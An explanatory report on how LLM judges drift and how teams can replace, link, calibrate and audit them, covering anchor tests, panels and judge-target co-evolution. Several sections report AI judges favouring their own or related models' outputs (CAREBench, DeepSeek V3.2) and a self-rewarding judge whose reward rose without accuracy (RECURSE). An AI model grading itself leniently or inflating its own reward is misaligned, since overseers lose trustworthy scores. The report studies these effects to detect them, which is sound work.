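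The anchor set needs refreshing when the product starts handling new topics or formats, when nearly all the anchors get top marks, or when the judge agrees with people much less on recent outputs than on the anchors. Keeping some old anchors is still useful, because a judge that suits current work may do worse on older work. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a code judge's prompt using records of which changes developers accepted or abandoned. The rewritten judge agreed better with those outcomes on 17 recent changes (0.51, up from 0.16), but the previous judge did better on 16 older ones. The samples are tiny, but a team that tested on only one set would have missed either the gain or the loss.

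Some of each new batch of human labels should stay out of any tuning of the judge. Netflix adds its weekly labels to the pool it uses to improve the judge's rubric. This is a good use for them, but a judge will usually look more accurate on examples that shaped its rubric. If the team also calculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from those examples, it will correct too little for the judge's errors.

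## What should be done with old scores when a judge has to be replaced?

A team that replaces its judge should keep the old scores and, if it still has the outputs behind them, have the new judge score those outputs too. This puts the whole series on one scale. Converting the old scores with a formula takes less compute, but it works only if both judges rank outputs in much the same order.

The replacement goes as follows:

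1. Save the target's raw outputs and the prompts that produced them, starting long before any replacement. Without them, nobody can rescore anything.
2. While the old judge still runs, have both judges score the same outputs, preferably several times.
3. Use those scores to find out how the new judge differs.
4. Depending on the answer, convert the old scores, rescore the old outputs, or reject the new judge.
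5. Mark the change of judge in every published chart or table that spans it, and don't draw one unbroken line through it.

A team can run both judges only until the provider shuts the old one down, and providers may give as little as two weeks' notice. After that, the team can still run the new judge on outputs that the old one has already scored, but it can no longer measure the old judge's test–retest noise or use it to score anything new.

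Exam boards link tests in a similar way. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) lists several designs. In the simplest, the single-group design, the same people take both tests. People may tire or learn from the first test, so in the counterbalanced design half of them take the tests in the opposite order. A judge keeps no memory between separate calls, so the order doesn't matter unless the new judge's prompt includes the old score. The team should leave the old score out. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges saw an unchanged answer with a randomly chosen earlier score, and concludes that such scores compromise the independence of the new grade.

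### A test before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a test to diagnose the change and choose a response. Both judges score a few dozen anchors, some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The team then asks three questions in order, one for each kind of change described earlier (lost resolution, a changed order and a moved origin).

| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new judge still distinguish between outputs? | More than half of its scores are the same number, or the separation of clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | Don't deploy it |
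| Has the ranking changed? | Kendall's tau between the two judges is lower than between two runs of either judge | Rescore, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the level of the scores moved? | The judges disagree about whether to accept more than 10% of the anchors | Calibrate on the anchors |

The order of the questions matters because calibration can repair only the third kind of change.

Zhang and Yang estimate that scoring the anchors with both judges takes about 200 calls. Scoring 48 anchors twice with each judge would take 192. In their own checks on commercial models, they ran each judge three times, or 288 calls, which would cost less than 50 cents at the price Li reported.

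The choice of anchors matters more than the cost. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws had no clean anchors or no flawed ones, so they couldn't calculate the separation for those draws. With a fixed share of each kind, about 24 anchors were enough to reproduce the full set's verdict on Qwen and Gemma at least 94% of the time.

A collapsed judge is harder to catch with the separation figure alone. The new Mistral-Small had a separation of 0.24, close to the threshold of 0.30, and when the researchers resampled the anchors, its separation fell below the threshold only 51% of the time. The share of identical scores is a much clearer sign, at around 90% against a threshold of 50%. With both measures, the test gave the right verdict on Mistral in 84% of draws with 12 anchors and in all draws with 32.

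### Does the test give the right answer?

Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and formally wrote them down only after they had data on the three open-weight updates, so getting those three right is weak evidence that the thresholds work. Any disagreement threshold from 2% to 12% would have done equally well on them, which at least suggests that the exact 10% figure isn't critical.

They then froze two of the three thresholds and tried the test on two pairs of commercial models. In the DeepSeek pair, the second model is a larger one from the same range, not an update of the first.

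| | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average anchor score | 5.96 → 5.25 | 4.75 → 5.48 |
| Shift | 0.45 SD stricter | 0.42 SD more lenient |
| Separation of clean and flawed | 3.52 → 3.11 | 1.78 → 2.12 |
| Disagreement about acceptance | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Verdict | Calibrate | Calibrate |

On the main pool of 220 proposals, the shift between the GPT judges was larger (0.73 SD), and they disagreed about 33% of the proposals. Isotonic calibration, which fits a conversion that need not be linear but never reverses the order of two scores, cut the disagreement to 19%, from 72 proposals to 42. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably test–retest noise, but a team that used the converted scores for individual decisions would still get many different results.

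The researchers had planned to check whether calibration brought the old judge's shortlist closer to the new judge's. It made no difference, because a conversion that preserves the order can't change who is in the top 30%. They calculated the drop in disagreement from 33% to 19% afterwards. They did not score the pool with the DeepSeek judges, so that pair tests only the diagnosis, not whether calibration would have helped.

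The two frozen thresholds covered collapse and disagreement about acceptance. Zhang and Yang left out the question about ranking, but including it would have changed the verdict on the GPT pair. Kendall's tau on the anchors was 0.85 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of the same model. Under the full test, the team should have rescored its outputs or kept the old judge.

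All three open-weight updates fail the ranking question too. The question has no margin, so even a slight change in the ranking can count as a failure, and a team that follows the test literally may rarely reach calibration. A better test would count the decisions that the new ranking changes beyond the usual noise. Updating the GPT judge replaced 27% of the shortlist, while a second run of GPT-5.5 replaced 18%. A team that tracks a monthly average could ignore the extra nine percentage points, but a team that awards grants probably shouldn't.

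The result for GPT was also close to the threshold. Six of 48 anchors crossed the cut-off, and if only four had, the test would not have indicated a need for calibration. When Zhang and Yang tried smaller sets of anchors, only about 70% gave the same result as the full set, so they advise scoring a larger pool when a result is near a threshold.

Neither commercial pair included a collapsed judge, so the only evidence that the test detects one comes from Mistral, which the researchers had already seen. No team has yet tried the test on a replacement that the researchers didn't choose, and Zhang and Yang list this as one of the next experiments. Until then, the thresholds are reasonable starting points, and a team should adjust them to the decisions it makes with the scores.

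### How many old outputs need rescoring?

Rescoring everything is often simplest. At Li's price, rescoring 10,000 stored outputs would cost about $16. A team with millions of outputs or a much more expensive judge may want to rescore only some of them and convert the other scores.

Zhang and Yang simulated this by giving several methods the same number of calls to the new judge. Each method had to reproduce the shortlist that the new judge would choose if it rescored every proposal. They scored each method by F1, which for two lists of equal length is the share of entries that appear on both.

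For Qwen, the overlap was 78% without calibration and 83% with isotonic calibration. Calibration can't reorder the old scores among themselves, so the gain came from putting them on the same scale as the new judge's scores. Otherwise, when the new judge has rescored only some proposals, proposals would rank too high or too low depending on which judge scored them. Adding a Bayesian model raised the overlap to 90–94% with 80 to 150 calls.

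A closer match with the new judge did not mean a better shortlist. The researchers also compared each shortlist's average soundness mark from human reviewers with that of the best possible list of the same length. Isotonic calibration fell short by 0.32 points and the Bayesian method by 0.46. So a team should decide beforehand whether it wants to predict the new judge's choices or pick the best work.

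For Gemma, the old scores already produced a list almost as good as the best one. Zhang and Yang say this is because the update's effect did not fall around the shortlist's cut-off, but that is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same update replaced 39% of the shortlist. They excluded the collapsed Mistral judge, which left only two usable updates. The simulation therefore doesn't show which method is best in general, but it shows that a modest number of extra calls can recover most of the new judge's shortlist.

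Old scores are still useful after rescoring because they record what a team knew when it decided to ship a release. The new judge may also be less accurate on old outputs, as some of Singh and colleagues' retrained judges were. A published series can show both sets of scores for the period when both are available.

### Linking to the last judge or to human labels

A team that can't rescore old outputs, perhaps because it had to delete its users' conversations, can keep the series comparable in two ways. It can link each new judge to its predecessor by measuring the average difference between them on items both have scored, then adding up these differences across replacements. Or it can calibrate each judge separately to human labels.

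Error builds up along a chain of links, and Puhan (2007) warns in *Scale Drift in Equating on a Test That Employs Cut Scores* that it can eventually make exam scores from different periods no longer comparable.

Suppose that every link and every calibration has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6.6 points out of 1,000, the figure from Sunkavalli's simulated change of essay judge. The variances of independent errors add, so the error after k links has a standard deviation of 6.6 × √k. For four links, which connect five judges, that is about 13 points. If the team calibrated each judge to human labels instead, a comparison of any two judges, such as the first and fifth, would involve only two errors. Its standard deviation would be 6.6 × √2, or about 9 points, however many judges came between them.

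On these assumptions, linking is more precise than calibration for a single replacement (6.6 points against 9.3). The two methods are equally precise after two replacements, and calibration is more precise from the third onwards.

If every link is wrong by 6.6 points in the same direction, four links give an error of 26 points, instead of the 13 they would give if the errors were independent. This could happen if a team's anchors always understate how far a judge has moved, as Zhang and Yang's anchors seem to have done for GPT-5.5.

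Errors can also cancel. Suppose all five judges score the same anchors and the team keeps the results. If m₁ is the first judge's average on the anchors, m₂ the second's and so on, the four links add up to:

(m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂) + (m₄ − m₃) + (m₅ − m₄) = m₅ − m₁

The scores from the three middle judges cancel out, so the chain is exactly as good as a direct comparison of the first and last judges. Sampling error accumulates only when different links use different items, or when the team reruns a judge and gets slightly different scores.

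Reusing anchors also helps with human calibration. The 6.6-point error in Sunkavalli's simulation is for the corrected change between two versions. It is probably that low because both versions marked the same 100 essays, so the human marks cancelled out. After correction by a mean offset, a judge's mark for one essay typically differed from the human mark by 160 points, so the average difference over 100 essays would have a standard error of about 16 points. If a team calibrated two judges on separate sets of 100 essays, the error in the difference between them would be about 23 points.

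Using the same anchors for every judge can therefore matter more than choosing between linking and calibrating. Exam boards have a related practice called multiple linking, in which they connect each new test to several earlier ones. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2011) studied it as a way to slow scale drift, using data from 44 administrations of the SAT, the American college admissions test. *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking* (Liu, Guo and Dorans, 2014) concluded that it promises more consistent results than a single link and recommended it whenever possible. A team that has stored its judges' anchor scores can easily do the same, comparing a new judge with every earlier one without running the earlier ones again.

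Links alone can't show whether the original scale was right. If the first judge was 50 points too severe, even a perfect chain of links will carry that error forward indefinitely. Human labels on the anchors can reveal the error.

### Would a panel of judges help?

A team could also average the scores of several judges, so that replacing one of them changes the result less. If one judge in a panel of three becomes 133 points more severe, as Claude Sonnet did, the panel's average falls by 44 points. A panel also makes the change easier to diagnose, because if one judge's scores fall while the other two judges' scores for the same outputs stay level, that judge has probably changed. But the team has to replace judges more often, since each of the three is retired on a different date, so the scores have more frequent, though smaller, breaks.

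Panels are less effective at removing errors, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers often express this as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten independent judges if ρ is 0, but as only one if ρ is 1.

Yang and colleagues measured this correlation for juries in which one model votes several times. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. With the smallest Qwen3 judge, accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because this judge was wrong more often than right, adding independent votes would have lowered the majority's accuracy. The tiny change mainly shows that its votes were nearly always the same.

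Mixing judges from different companies helps, but less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of small open models with panels of leading ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops.

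| Panel | Error correlation | Votes | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, repeated (Yang and colleagues) | 0.94–0.97 | 5 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, repeated (Yang and colleagues) | 0.66–0.71 | 5 | 1.3–1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 |
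| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |

The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random error, not how accurate the panel is. The ten votes from small open models are the most independent in the table, but those judges were right only 63% of the time on average. The three leading judges averaged 92% on the same questions, and their majority vote reached 93%. On a second dataset, about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their individual average of 71%.

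A panel also doesn't always beat its best member. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%, but on two other datasets the best judge was ahead by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every individual judge. Comparing a panel with its best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, since a team doesn't know in advance which judge will be best.

A panel can also make a result look more certain than it is. Ten judges who each compare 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but those votes aren't all independent evidence. On one group of questions, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between two sets of answers in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

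These studies compared fixed panels and didn't follow one through a series of updates. A panel is a reasonable way to reduce the break in scores when one judge is replaced, if the team can afford the extra calls, but it still needs anchors and human labels. A second judge from another family is likely to improve accuracy more than a second vote from the same one.

### What to record with each score

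A later reader needs to know which judge produced a score and under what conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives some of this information. After OpenAI updated several alignment tests on September 22, 2026, it added a note to the main text, put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, and listed the change in a dated log. The card also warns that graders, policies and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare its scores directly with those in earlier reports.

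OpenAI therefore publishes comparison scores for some older models in the new report. But it says these scores may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. If an older model's score differs between two reports, readers may not be able to tell whether the grader or the model changed.

The target's settings matter too. Astra's launch results came with a note that scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the model's settings for how long it reasons. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its tests.

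Corrected scores are more useful when the uncorrected ones appear beside them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both for HealthBench, a test of health advice on which longer answers tend to score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 before a correction for length and 55.0 after it. The report also gives the average length and the formula, so readers who disagree with the correction can undo it.

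Yang and colleagues recommend recording the judge's raw replies, how many of them the code could read, what it did with the others, and how it handled ties. Their list, combined with what linking and rescoring require, suggests the following minimum record.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The date, and the target's exact version and settings | Telling a new target from a new judge |
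| The target's raw outputs and their prompts | Rescoring with a later judge |
| The judge's exact version or file hash, prompt, rubric, score range and decoding settings | Checking whether two scores came from the same judge configuration |
| The judge's raw replies, the rule for reading them, and the number of unreadable replies and ties | Ruling out the scoring code as the cause of a change |
| The number of runs or judges, how the team combined them, and their error correlation | Judging how much evidence lies behind an average |
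| The judge's scores for each anchor, with the human labels | Linking to earlier and later judges |
| The score before and after any correction, with the correction's margin of error | Undoing or improving the correction |

If a team has to delete the outputs, the anchor scores become the most important part of the record, because without them nobody can link the old scores to a new judge.

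## What happens when the judge changes in step with the model it grades?

When a judge and its target change together, the score can stay the same even if quality falls. The new judge may score the new target's style higher than the old judge did, and rescoring old outputs won't show this because none of them are in that style. To detect the drop in quality, a team needs evidence from outside the pair, such as human ratings of the new outputs.

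A judge and a target can change together in three ways. The simplest is for both to come from the same model family. A team that builds its chatbot on one company's model and grades it with another model from that company may upgrade both in the same month, especially if the company retires the old versions together. Second, models from different companies can pick up the same habits by training on the same texts, or on text that a third model wrote. Third, developers can train the judge on the target's outputs, often while training the target to earn higher scores from the judge.

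The routes need different remedies. Switching to another company's judge avoids a shared family but may do little about shared data. The third route carries an extra risk because training rewards any answer the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

### A six-point fall that nobody sees

Suppose a team updates its chatbot and its judge at the same time. These figures are invented.

| | Old outputs | New outputs |
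|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 70 | 64 |
| Old judge | 70 | 64 |
| New judge | 70 | 70 |

The dashboard shows 70 both before and after the update. If the team rescores its anchors, which are old outputs, the old and new judges both give 70, so the judge seems not to have changed. An anchor monitor like Li's would raise no alarm for the anchors or the new outputs. Adding more old outputs to the anchor set would only make the team more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the judge is unchanged.

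If the old judge still runs, its score of 64 for the new outputs shows that something is wrong. In the two-by-two table used earlier to separate judge and target effects, the judge's entire change is interaction:

(70 − 64) − (70 − 70) = +6

But the team can't tell from the interaction which judge is right. Perhaps the new chatbot writes shorter answers, and the old judge unfairly marked short answers down. Human raters might then give the new outputs 70, and the new judge would be better at recognising quality. The judges' four scores would be the same whether the new judge was biased or better at recognising quality. If human raters gave the new outputs 67, half of the six points would be bias and half would be better recognition.

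A team can settle the question with few human labels. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, the typical error after correction was equivalent to 16 points on a 100-point scale. With that much spread, the sample-size formula for anchors gives (2.8 × 16 / 6)², or about 56 human-labelled new outputs, for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap. This assumes the team already knows the new judge's usual gap from human raters on old outputs.

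### Do judges favour their relatives?

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers. An answer that won in both orders got one point, and if the verdict changed with the order, each answer got half a point.

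The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others can reflect the quality of the answers as well as favouritism. Each judge's average support for the four families must add up to 200%, because every comparison splits one point between two of them. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62%, which leaves an average of 46% for the other three, a gap of 16 points. But Qwen's answers were also the strongest overall, and judges from other families rated them highly too.

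Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers' family fixed and compared the judges. The last column below shows the obvious measure for contrast.

| Answers from | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other judges | Difference (points) | Obvious measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
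| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

(The Llama difference is 3.4 before rounding.) Yi's judge had seemed unbiased only because Yi's answers were weak. It favoured its own model family as much as Qwen's judge did. The average preference was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

This comparison removes differences in the families' overall strength, but a Qwen judge might still detect real merits in Qwen's answers that other judges miss. To check, the researchers used 248 pairs on which two people had agreed without knowing which models wrote the answers. Adding the human verdict to a regression barely changed the same-family effect, from 0.37 to 0.38. That is decent evidence of bias, though the two people agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs they labelled.

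Familiarity may explain much of the preference. On average, judges assigned tokens in a relative's answer about twice the probability they assigned tokens in an unrelated model's answer. When the researchers added this measure to the regression, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make a relative's text both more predictable and more appealing. If familiarity is the cause, the second route is also a concern, because a model's text could be familiar to a judge trained on similar data, even if different companies made the two.

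The size of the preference also depends on the method, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 ways of running the analysis. In 55.4% of pairs, the winner changed when the answers were swapped. Each of those pairs counted as a tie, which hides any preference on that pair. The results come from fairly old, open models, so a current commercial judge could behave differently.

### A judge that goes easier on itself

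*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found a preference among newer commercial models. The benchmark uses 500 prompts to test whether a model recognises risks to children, such as a request for help winning a child's trust for harmful purposes. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each judge whether a reply is acceptable.

The researchers fitted a regression to 7,489 verdicts, with separate terms for each judge's strictness and each responding model's overall failure rate. Another term indicated whether the judge and the responding model came from the same family. Its coefficient was −0.350, so the odds of a failing verdict were about 30% lower when they did. A judge that would otherwise fail 30% of a model's replies would fail about 23% if the model came from its own family.

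The regression covers five responding models, and three of them are the judges themselves. Whenever a judge graded a model from its own family, it was grading its own replies, so the result is evidence about self-preference but not about how a judge treats a newer model from its own family. The regression also lacks a human verdict on each reply, so if Opus is unusually good at recognising when it has handled a risk well, that skill would be counted as leniency.

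Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, and self-preference was too small to reverse a difference that large. The benchmark gives Opus 70% of the weight in its combined score, but Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate when the researchers removed Opus from the panel. Two versions of one product usually differ much less, so a seven-point shift in failure rate could easily reverse their order.

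### Small and reversed preferences

Other studies find that self-preference depends heavily on the judge, and that some judges favour other models' answers over their own. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six models answer 150 prompts and score their own and one another's answers from 1 to 10. They used the average score from the other five judges as a proxy for quality. On average, a model gave its own answers 0.38 points more than this proxy predicted. Gemma-4-26B-A4B gave itself an extra 0.82, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no self-preference. The method depends on the other judges being right. If all five missed a strength in a model's answer, the model could look biased for scoring it correctly.

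A judge's preference for its own answers also depends on the subject. Casu and colleagues note that an earlier study by Pombal, Rei and Martins found that Haiku 4.5 strongly favored its own programming answers but disfavored its own medical ones.

Casu and colleagues also looked at how judges scored other models of their own type. Three of the six were diffusion models, which produce many words at once and refine them, and three were ordinary models that write one word after another. Two judges, DiffusionGemma and Haiku, gave lower scores to models of their own type, by 0.46 and 0.21 points. So being the same type as the judge doesn't guarantee a model a higher score.

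Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that seemed equally good. Two separate models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 20 models' answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

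Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. These figures rely on two language models to identify answers of equal quality. When human experts grouped a set of deliberately difficult answers by quality, their groupings agreed with the automatic ones on 79.8% of pairs.

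Self-preference practically disappeared in a study with no written answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then score the selections on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but most other judges also rated them highly. After the researchers controlled for each judge's severity and the general quality of each model's selections, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

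This fits the familiarity explanation, because every model chose from the same ready-made sentences and so couldn't write in its own style. It doesn't show that judges are neutral about text.

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections labeled "your own selection" about 0.4 points higher than those credited to another language model, regardless of who had actually made them. A team can avoid this particular bias by removing model names and similar clues before grading.

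### A fixed preference is not joint drift

All these studies measure a preference at one point in time, so they aren't evidence of joint drift. A fixed preference, like any fixed bias, cancels when a team compares two versions of its product. The trend becomes misleading if the preference grows or shrinks, or if the team switches its product or judge to another model family.

Results from Yang, Hu and colleagues for two versions of DeepSeek suggest that a judge's preference for its own answers can change. DeepSeek V3-0324 chose its own answers over equally good ones in 39.5% of pairs, close to its baseline of 37.1%. The later DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 56.6% of pairs, against a baseline of 34.1%. A team that used DeepSeek to judge a DeepSeek product, and updated both, could have seen its product win far more often against rivals of similar quality.

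This is only one pair, and the study wasn't designed to compare versions. V3.2 might also write slightly better answers that the 0.25-point margin fails to separate. To demonstrate joint drift, researchers would have to update a judge and its target together several times, score all the outputs with every version of the judge, and collect human ratings for each new target. None of these preference studies did this, so we don't know how often joint drift hides a real regression.

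### Can a judge safely learn alongside its target?

Developers have a good reason to train the judge and the model together. The earlier experiments on stale judges showed that a judge can stop telling good answers from bad if it doesn't learn about the model's new answers as the model improves. But the source of the judge's training matters, because a judge that learns from its own verdicts may just become more confident in its mistakes.

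*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without using the judge's own scores as labels. Three models learn in turn: a challenger that writes difficult tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers. The judge is a reward model, which returns a number without a written explanation.

The judge learns from pairs of answers, and the label for each pair depends on how the models produced the answers. In half of the pairs, the solver's answer is labelled better than the challenger's, because only the solver practises answering. In the other half, the solver answers the same task both in a single attempt and in parts, which the challenger combines, and the combined answer is labelled better.

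Some of these labels were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 88% of the first kind at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with only 21% of the second kind in the first round, so most of those first-round labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round it agreed with more than half, and eventually with 70–80%.

The judge still improved over ten rounds, with its accuracy on RM-Bench, an outside benchmark for reward models, rising from 92.61% to 93.95%. Most of the gain came on hard pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, so polished style seems to affect the judge's decisions less than before. Accuracy on easy pairs fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%.

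The solver also benefited from a judge that changed with it. With a frozen judge, the solver improved at about the same pace for three rounds, then levelled off. It finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on writing and chat. The writing and chat figure is less certain because a Qwen model graded some of those tests and the solver was also a Qwen model. If the grader favoured both versions of the solver equally, the bias would cancel in the comparison, but a preference for habits that only one version had learned would not.

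Chu and colleagues had to measure progress with outside benchmarks because the judge changed every round. The average score it gave in round ten can't be compared with the average it gave in round one, even though it had become a better judge.

The updated judge in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* helped its target more than the earlier version did, but it too needed outside information. Part of the judge's training rewards yes/no criteria that separate the target's answers. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is v(1 − v), which is highest when half of them meet it and zero when all or none do. Swapping every yes and no gives the same reward, so a criterion that favours the worse half of the answers earns as much as one that favours the better half.

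The system therefore also learns which direction is better from lists of seven answers already ranked by quality. Without these lists, its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 58.1% to 56.9%. The drop is modest, but the experiment covered only one period of training, and errors could have more time to build up over many rounds.

### How self-training can inflate a score

A judge can learn to produce reasoning that a copy of itself rewards. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to grade answers against a list of rules. A copy of the same model checked the judge's reasoning and supplied its reward, and the researchers updated the copy to match the judge after every step.

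In one version, the judge and the checker both answered yes or no to each rule. Training made the judge answer yes more often. The checker had the same weights and used the same format, so it also answered yes more often, and its yes answers were the judge's reward. The reward kept rising but the judge's accuracy did not. When the checker instead gave one overall score from 0 to 4, accuracy improved as the reward rose.

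Even this version could go on for too long. Late in training, the judge continued to improve on difficult rules while the checker's scores became less reliable. Liu and colleagues used 100 human-checked prompts, which they kept out of training, to decide when to stop. They combined the judge's accuracy, A, with the checker's average error, e, measured as a fraction of its scale:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

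The checker's error counts twice in V because training compares pairs of scores, and either score can be wrong. Suppose the judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 83% while the checker's error grows from 10% to 15%. V then falls from 0.867 to 0.843, so the team should go back to the earlier version even though its judge was less accurate.

With this method, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 12.9 points on a human-checked set, and a 27-billion-parameter one gained 3.9. Those gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers used human-checked prompts to choose when to stop, but the models also improved on other benchmarks.

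### When the judge decides which version to keep

The judge's reliability matters more when a loop also uses its judge to decide whether to replace the current target. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies such loops in simulated driving and robotics. One judge is a learned critic that predicts driving scores, and the other is a classifier that detects whether a robot arm has completed its task. Neither is a language model, but each loop uses its judge to train the target and then to approve it.

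The researchers compared each loop's judge with a sealed judge, whose test conditions and scores stay hidden from the training process. They split the difference between the reported gain and the sealed gain into two parts:

reported gain − sealed gain = judge error + transfer gap

Judge error occurs when the loop's judge grades the loop's data incorrectly. The transfer gap is the part of a real improvement on that data that doesn't carry over to new conditions.

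The driving models trained on scenes from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the sealed judge scored them in Boston. In the first round, a critic that had learned from its own preferences overstated the gain by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.045 for a critic that had learned from true scores. When the first critic chose which versions to keep, every run of the loop kept one new version, and that version was worse in Boston than the one it replaced.

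The critic's false-positive rate also rose from 0.164 to 0.383 in Boston. The increase appears to come from the unfamiliar city rather than from judge and target drifting together over successive rounds, because the figures are for the critic before the first round of retraining. It is a reason to be cautious about trusting a judge on new material.

Even a perfectly accurate judge would not have solved the problem if it had seen only the loop's own scenes. In a separate set of runs, 8 of 15 new versions improved on those scenes but did worse in Boston, so such a judge would have kept them.

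The loop's judge could also be too strict. In a driving loop designed to produce real gains, the sealed test confirmed all 11 improvements in the first round, while the critic accepted one. The driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the sealed test made the decisions, and to 0.649 when the critic did.

The results for the robot arm were less clear. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. Yet the final versions it selected succeeded 21 percentage points more often than the starting versions, compared with 18 points for those the sealed judge selected. On new starting positions, the gains were 2 points for the classifier's selections and 6 for the sealed judge's. A judge inside the loop can make many mistakes and still help overall, at least under familiar conditions.

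### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

A company that uses its own models to measure their progress has a similar problem. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

The two months are more comparable if the same model rated both with the same prompt. In that case, judge drift can't explain the rise, although the rater might still interpret the newer kind of work differently. If the model or prompt changed, part of the rise could come from a looser standard for what counts as leading a piece of work. The size of the increase doesn't rule this out, because MagicSchool's measured failure rate fell almost to zero when the company reworked its judges, even though the replies were unchanged.

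The research on self-preference doesn't apply directly, because it deals with the quality of answers, not who deserves credit for a project. The closest experiment may be the one with false labels, in which judges gave higher scores to selections they believed were their own. A team could prevent this by hiding the author, but a model that has to decide whether Claude or a person led a project needs to know what each of them did.

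A reasonable check would be to have one fixed rater, preferably from another company, classify a random sample of projects from both months. Staff who know the work could classify the same sample. If all the raters found a similar rise, the exact percentage would matter less.

### Evidence from outside the pair

Fresh human labels are the most direct way to reveal the hidden six-point fall. The team should choose new outputs at random and mix in some old ones as unmarked controls. This makes sense whenever the judge and target change at about the same time, even if the score hasn't moved.

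Between rounds of labelling, a judge from an unrelated family can provide a quick check. The team should pin its version and avoid updating it in the same month as the main judge. In the invented example, the unrelated judge might score the new outputs at 64 while the related one gives 70. The team would then need human labels to find out which was right. If both judges gave 70, that would be only partly reassuring, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

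Removing related judges from a panel can leave some products with stricter judges than others, because each product may then have a different set of judges. It is better to use the same panel for every product and then check whether the result changes without the related judge. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two competitors reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

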